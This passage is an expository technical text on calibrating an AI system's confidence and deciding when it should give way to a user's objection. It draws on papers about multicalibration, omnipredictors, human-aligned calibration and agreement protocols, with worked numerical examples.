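An online guarantee covers the whole sequence of questions, so it can hold even if calibration is poor for part of that sequence. In the earlier example with 100,000 questions, the running total of calibration errors for a group and confidence level could reach about 1,000. That is enough for 5,000 answers in a row to be 20 points overconfident after a model update. The algorithm may adapt much faster in practice, but this isn't guaranteed.

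Feedback is a larger difficulty, because a mistake in medical advice may take months to appear and the reports that users choose to send are a biased sample. If the assistant is right 80% of the time, and users report half of its wrong answers but only a tenth of its right ones, then 44% of the reported answers are right. An algorithm that learned from those reports would set the confidence score 36 percentage points too low.

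A developer can avoid this bias by having people check a random sample of answers from each domain. Checking 100 answers in each of the 50 domains from the earlier budget takes 250 hours at three minutes per answer. She could spread the work over several months and repeat all of it whenever the model changes.

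## Does multicalibrated confidence tell an assistant when to give way to a user?

As in the umbrella example, someone who has only a calibrated score does best to treat it as the true probability, whatever her stakes. A fixed adjustment, such as treating every 80% as 60%, can't improve on that.

A user usually has more than the assistant's confidence score, though. She can look at the question, and she may know things the assistant doesn't.

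### One score for users with different stakes

Omniprediction extends the guarantee to rules that use the question. A loss function assigns a loss to each action when the answer is right and when it is wrong. A score is an omnipredictor for a list of loss functions and a list of rules if, for every loss function on the first list, acting on the score gives an average loss at most ε higher than that of the best rule on the second. The developer doesn't need to know in advance which of these loss functions a user has.

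The paper *Omnipredictors* showed that multicalibration is enough for all convex losses that change gradually with the action. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* gives a more direct argument using simulated outcomes. If outcomes really came from the score, the score would be the true probability and no rule could beat acting on it. This carries over to real outcomes under two conditions:

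- Acting on the score costs about as much on real outcomes as on simulated ones. The paper calls this decision OI, and calibration guarantees it.
- Each rule on the list costs about as much on real outcomes as on simulated ones. This is hypothesis OI, a form of multiaccuracy.

The capitals-and-citations example shows what the second condition adds. As before, checking an answer takes one minute and relying on a wrong one loses four. With the flat 80% score, a user trusts everything and loses 0.8 minutes per answer on both real and simulated outcomes, so the first condition holds. The rule "trust capitals, check citations" would lose 0.9 minutes per answer on simulated outcomes but only 0.58 on real ones, so the flat score fails the second condition. On real outcomes, the rule also loses less than trusting everything. If the score is instead right in each domain, a user who acts on it follows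 that rule.

If every rule on the list gives a yes-or-no answer, such as "trust" or "check", calibrated multiaccuracy is enough for any bounded loss. It also takes much less computation to reach. The paper's bound on the number of calls to a weak learner is proportional to 1/σ² for calibrated multiaccuracy and 1/(α²σ⁴) for multicalibration, where α is the tolerance and σ is the correlation the learner is guaranteed to find. With both at 0.1, that is 100 calls against a million, ignoring constant factors.

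### Calibrating only for the decisions people make

A developer who knows which decisions depend on the confidence score can require less than full calibration. Zhao and co-authors proposed decision calibration in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021). In a slightly stronger version that later papers use, predictions must be right on average among all the cases where they lead to the same best action. If a user trusts answers above 75% confidence and checks the rest, mean confidence must equal accuracy both among the trusted answers and among the checked ones. Full calibration would instead set a separate condition for every confidence level.

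The guarantee is correspondingly weaker. Suppose half the trusted answers have 80% confidence and are right 70% of the time, while the other half have 90% confidence and are always right. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the score is decision-calibrated for this user. She loses an average of 0.6 minutes per trusted answer, as she expects, and would lose more by checking them all. But she would lose only 0.5 minutes per answer if she checked just those with 80% confidence. A user with different stakes would also use a different confidence threshold, and mean confidence isn't guaranteed to match accuracy on either side of it.

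### What an objection changes

None of these guarantees covers what happens after a user disputes an answer. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers with 80% confidence, 800 of them are right, and users dispute 10% of the right answers (80) and half of the wrong ones (100). Then 80 of the 180 disputed answers (44%) are right, compared with 720 of the 820 undisputed answers (88%).

The score can be perfectly calibrated in every domain and still have this gap. If users object at these rates in every domain, medical answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time overall, but only 44% of the time when the user disputes them. Disputed answers could not have been one of the groups used to calibrate the score, because users object only after the score is computed. The assistant therefore needs a second score, computed after the objection and calibrated on groups that include disputed answers.

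How far confidence should fall after an objection depends on how much more often users object to wrong answers than to right ones. The odds that the answer was right were 4 to 1 before the objection, and users object five times as often to wrong answers, so the odds fall to 4 to 5, or about 44%. If users objected to 40% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, the odds would fall only to 3.2 to 1, or about 76%.

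Even 44% is an average over different kinds of user, and it doesn't say whether the user's own answer is any better. Suppose specialists ask half the questions and dispute 2% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, while everyone else disputes 18% and 40%. The totals are the same as before:

| Who objects | Disputed answers | Assistant right | User right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 68 | 8 (12%) | 50 (74%) | 10 (15%) |
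| Other users | 112 | 72 (64%) | 20 (18%) | 20 (18%) |
| Everyone | 180 | 80 (44%) | 70 (39%) | 30 (17%) |

An assistant that treats all users alike should lower its confidence to 44% but keep its answer, because the user's alternative is right even less often. Across the 180 disputes, it would give the right answer in 80 if it always held firm and in 70 if it always gave way. If it gave way only to specialists, it would give the right answer in 122.

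The best response also depends on how much time an error loses. If a check takes one minute and an error loses four, someone who adopts the specialist's answer loses 1.06 minutes on average, so even then the best response is to recommend checking. If an error loses two minutes, giving way to the specialist is better.

### When the user has a confidence of her own

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, study a person who combines a classifier's confidence with her own. They argue that a rational person relies on the classifier's prediction at least as much when either confidence is higher. They then prove that in infinitely many situations, every policy that follows this rule is worse than the best possible policy, even though the classifier is perfectly calibrated and the person's confidence rises with the true success rate.

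A small example shows how. Before seeing the assistant's confidence, the user is either doubtful or confident that the answer is right. The four combinations are equally common, and the cells give accuracy:

| | Assistant 60% confident | Assistant 80% confident |
|---|---|---|
| User doubtful | 40% | 90% |
| User confident | 80% | 70% |
| All answers | 60% | 80% |

The assistant's score is calibrated, and the user's confidence is informative too, since answers are right 65% of the time when she is doubtful and 75% when she is confident. At the earlier stakes, her best policy is to trust answers for the two combinations of her confidence and the assistant's where accuracy is above 75%, and to check the rest. She then loses an average of 0.80 minutes per answer. But under this policy she checks an answer that both she and the assistant are confident about, while trusting one that the assistant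 is less sure about. With the best policy that never does this, she loses 0.85 minutes per answer.

The remedy is a condition called human alignment, under which accuracy never falls when either the user's or the assistant's confidence rises. If it holds with a small error α, some sensible policy is close to the best possible. At these stakes, the bound on the extra loss is 5.5α minutes, or 0.275 minutes when α is 0.05, so the guarantee is loose.

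Multicalibration produces alignment if the groups are the user's own confidence levels. In the table, the corrected scores would be 40%, 90%, 80% and 70%, and the user could follow a 75% threshold. The levels don't overlap, so ordinary binning within each one is enough. But the score now takes the user's confidence as an input, so the assistant has to learn how sure she is before it can state its own confidence.

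Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for signs of this in existing data on four tasks, such as dating paintings and recognising cities from photographs. They used 15,063 predictions by 471 people in the US who saw a classifier's confidence. People's confidence rose with the classifier's, as the theory assumes. Their judgements were better after seeing the classifier's confidence than before on all four tasks, but were better than the classifier's own predictions only on the cities task, which had the best alignment.

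This supports the theory only weakly. Alignment was worst on an income-prediction task, where accuracy fell by as much as 30 points between cells in which it should have risen or stayed level. Yet people doing that task nearly matched the classifier's AUROC (79.9% against 80.0%). On the paintings task, the largest such fall was 6 points, but people's AUROC was 4.7 points below the classifier's. The tasks differ in many other ways, and the researchers urge caution because they didn't vary alignment within a single task.

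### Testing whether people add anything

Before building users' objections into a score, a developer can test whether the objections contain information that the score lacks. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) provides a method that divides cases into sets within which no model from a chosen class has more than a small covariance α with the outcome. Those models are therefore of little use for distinguishing between cases in the same set. The level sets of a suitably multicalibrated score approximately meet this condition. If human judgement still varies with the outcome inside such a set, people are using information that the models don't capture.

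The 1,000 answers at 80% confidence can serve as one of these sets. Code the human judgement as 1 if the user accepts the answer and 0 if she disputes it. The covariance with correctness is the share of answers that are right and accepted, minus the product of the two separate shares:

0.72 − 0.80 × 0.82 = 0.064

By the main theorem, predicting the outcome from the human judgement within the set gives a lower squared error than any model in the class, by at least four times the squared covariance, to within 2α. In this example, four times the squared covariance is 0.016. The exact gain over the flat 80% is 0.028, which is the squared covariance divided by the variance of the human judgement. The theorem can use a factor of four because a quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most ¼, so dividing by the variance multiplies the squared covariance by at least four. A second theorem covers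 models that give yes-or-no outputs. If any of them could account for what people contribute, the covariance would be at most √(α/2), or about 0.022 when α = 0.001. The covariance here is 0.064, so none of them can.

Alur and colleagues applied the method to 500 chest X-rays, eight leading algorithms and three radiologists. Overall, the radiologists were no better than the algorithms at detecting a collapsed lung. But all eight algorithms classified 148 of the patients as having the condition, and the radiologists correctly identified between 19% and 48% of the patients in that group who did not have it.

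That doesn't mean the hospital should defer to the radiologists on these patients. The reported rates imply that 106 of the 148 had the condition, so the algorithms were right on 71.6%. Two radiologists were right on 72.3% and the third on 65.5%. But a radiologist's "no" does change the probability that a patient has the condition. It was 49% when the first radiologist disagreed with the algorithms and 79% when she agreed. As with the disputed answers, an objection is good evidence against an answer but not a good replacement for it. The answer key was the majority view of five other radiologists, which may favour human readers somewhat.

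In a second experiment, people looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. A multicalibrated predictor was right 72.2% of the time, and the best group of human judges was right 67.3% of the time. The human guesses were still informative at every confidence level the predictor used.

Alur and colleagues also consider the reverse case, in which users decide when to follow the algorithm. One doctor might ignore a risk score for patients with high blood pressure, and another for patients over 65. If simple rules on visible features describe these habits, and the groups include those defined by these rules, one predictor can be nearly optimal for every doctor on the cases where she follows it. The guarantee weakens as she follows it less often, and it doesn't cover a doctor who overrides the score because of something only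 she has seen.

### When two models disagree

So far the human judgement has been an input to a score. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, by Aaron Roth, Alexander Tolbert and Scott Weinstein, instead uses disagreement between the two sides to find out who is wrong. Each side needs a model that gives a probability for every case, and both have to accept the same labelled data, which neither used for training.

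Suppose an assistant's score and a rival score differ by more than ε on a share α of all answers. The procedure, called Reconcile, works as follows:

1. Separate the disputed answers on which the assistant's score is higher from those on which it is lower, so that opposite errors can't cancel.
2. Compare each side's mean confidence with actual accuracy in both sets.
3. Patch the score with the most costly error, so that it is right on average in that set.
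4. Repeat until the scores differ by more than ε on less than a share α of the answers.

For example, on a fifth of its answers, the assistant may give 90% confidence where the rival gives 60%. If 65% of those answers are right, the assistant was 25 points too high and the rival 5 points too low. Lowering the assistant's confidence in those answers to 65% reduces its Brier score by 0.2 × 0.25² = 0.0125 and leaves the two confidence levels only 5 points apart.

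The process must end because each patch lowers one model's Brier score by at least a fixed amount. One of the two sets holds at least half the disagreement. The models' mean predictions on that set differ by more than ε, so at least one of them is off from the mean outcome by ε/2 or more. Patching the worst error therefore lowers that model's Brier score by at least (α/2) × (ε/2)² = αε²/8, or αε²/16 after rounding. If both scores start at 0.2, with ε = 0.2 and α = 0.1, this allows at most 1,600 patches. The number of labels needed is of order 1/(α³ε²), which is 25,000 here before constants and logarithms, however complicated the two models are.

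The two sides can agree without either having found the truth. In the earlier case of real and invented citations that no program could tell apart, both could agree that every citation has a 50% chance of being real. They will also still disagree on a small share of cases, and the paper suggests putting more resources into those, for example by sending them to a panel of experts.

A user in a chat has an opinion about one answer rather than a rival model, and a single outcome can't show that a confidence of 80% was wrong. The "contestable model" described later in the paper is closer to her situation. It comes with a fixed set of labelled data, and anyone can challenge it by naming a group of cases. If the group is large enough and the model's average prediction for it is clearly wrong, the model is patched. Otherwise the challenge fails. The number of challenges the data can support grows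 exponentially with the size of the dataset. A user who complains that the assistant keeps getting children's doses wrong has named such a group. Her complaint could make the assistant's confidence in later answers more accurate, but it wouldn't settle the current disagreement.

*Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) reports a 2024 extension by Du and co-authors that also requires the two models to agree on the best action in each case. This matters when, for example, the models predict 74% and 76% and a user's threshold for acting is 75%.

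### Agreement through conversation

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people can't agree to disagree if they start from the same prior probabilities and update them correctly on everything they observe. Once each knows the other's resulting probability, knows that the other knows it, and so on, the two probabilities must be equal. Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 how quickly such people come close to agreement by exchanging probabilities. But nobody can carry out the necessary calculations in a realistic case.

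Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, replace perfect rationality with calibration. An assistant and a user talk about one question after another. The assistant states a probability, the user replies with hers, the assistant revises its own, and so on until the two are within ε of each other. Then both learn the outcome. Each side has to be conversation-calibrated, which for the assistant means that at every round

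E[y − v | the assistant states v and the user last stated u] = 0

This condition is multicalibration with the user's last reply as the group. If the only possible reply were an objection, as in the disputed-answers example, it would require an assistant that started at 80% to move to 44%. The condition ignores earlier replies, which keeps the number of combinations to check manageable. If each statement can take ten values, each round has 100 combinations, compared with a million for a whole conversation of six messages.

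The proof that agreement comes quickly again uses squared error. Suppose the user states u and the assistant replies with v, which differs from u by more than ε. Because v is right on average across the conversations with this u and v, replacing u with v lowers their average squared error by (v − u)², which is more than ε². While at least a share δ of all conversations are still in disagreement, each round lowers the overall error by at least δε². The error starts at no more than 1, so after 1/(δε²) rounds at most a share δ of conversations can still be in disagreement. Longer conversations also end with more accurate probabilities.

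Perfect Bayesians with a correct prior are conversation-calibrated, so the theorem includes Aaronson's result as a special case. Collina and colleagues also give an algorithm that makes any existing model conversation-calibrated, whoever it talks to.

The worst-case requirements are discouraging for a chat. With ε and δ both at 0.1, the bound is 1,000 rounds, or 160 if the first probabilities have a squared error of 0.16. The algorithm also needs on the order of a billion conversations with known outcomes before the guarantee applies. No single user has that many, so the developer would have to treat all users as one partner. Real conversations may converge much sooner.

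In another version, the user only names the action she would take, such as using the answer or checking it, and the assistant does the same. Both must meet a conversational form of decision calibration, conditional on the two most recent actions. The bound drops to about 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds at the same tolerances. The results also extend to groups of people, and the number of rounds grows in proportion to the group's size.

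The guarantee of agreement depends on the user as well as the assistant. A user who insists on 10% whatever the assistant replies isn't calibrated, and the two may never agree. The assistant can still meet its own part of the condition, since the algorithm works however the user behaves. Its confidence then depends on how often answers were right after similar replies from users. If stubborn users are no more likely to object to wrong answers than to right ones, the assistant should stay at 80%.

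Two calibrated parties can also agree too early. Suppose an answer is right if exactly one of two independent claims is true, each claim has an even chance of being true, and the assistant knows whether the first is true while the user knows whether the second is. Both state 50% and the conversation ends, although together they know enough to be certain. Exchanging more probabilities would not help, but if either told the other what they knew, the other could work out whether the answer is right. Collina and colleagues cite separate work on when agreement does combine everything both sides know.

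### When the user gives reasons

In an ordinary chat, a user might write "that dose is for adults, and the leaflet gives half as much for children". She gives no probability and often doesn't say how confident she is. A result from Alur and colleagues covers this case by using a program to convert the text into a probability. If no linear adjustment would improve that probability within one of their sets, the guaranteed gain is the same as for a numerical judgement. The guarantee is only as useful as the program, because a program that gave every objection the same number would also qualify but would gain nothing.

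A natural next step is to group disputes by what the user writes, much as Fedorova and colleagues based groups on a model's written reasoning. A labelling model could record whether the user names a source, points to a specific step or only repeats the objection. Suppose users name a source in 60 of the 180 disputes, and the assistant is right in 10 of those and in 70 of the other 120. Its confidence should then be 17% after an objection with a source and 58% after one without. If the assistant is right equally often after one objection and after three, repetition should not change its confidence.

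These averages are a starting point for judging an argument. If the user points out a multiplication error, the assistant can redo the calculation, and the result matters far more than how often such objections were right in the past. Calibration requires the assistant's confidence after considering an argument to match its success rate, but it doesn't make the assistant good at judging arguments. An assistant that couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones could give 44% confidence after every objection and be perfectly calibrated on disputed answers.

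Users may also start to object to right answers more often if they find that objecting makes the assistant back down. If they objected to 40% of right answers instead of 10%, the assistant would be right in 320 of 420 disputes, or 76%, and a score still set to 44% would make it give way far too readily. Alur and colleagues exclude such changes by assuming a fixed distribution. Collina and colleagues' method allows for them but, like the other online methods, guarantees calibration only over the long run.

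Finally, someone has to check who was right in each dispute. Covering the same 50 domains and ten confidence levels as the earlier budget, but only for disputed answers, would take another 50,000 labels, or 2,500 hours. Pooling the domains reduces this to 1,000 labels and 50 hours, but assumes that a user's objection is about as strong a sign of error in medicine as in law. A developer could test that assumption first in the domains where wrongly giving way does the most harm.
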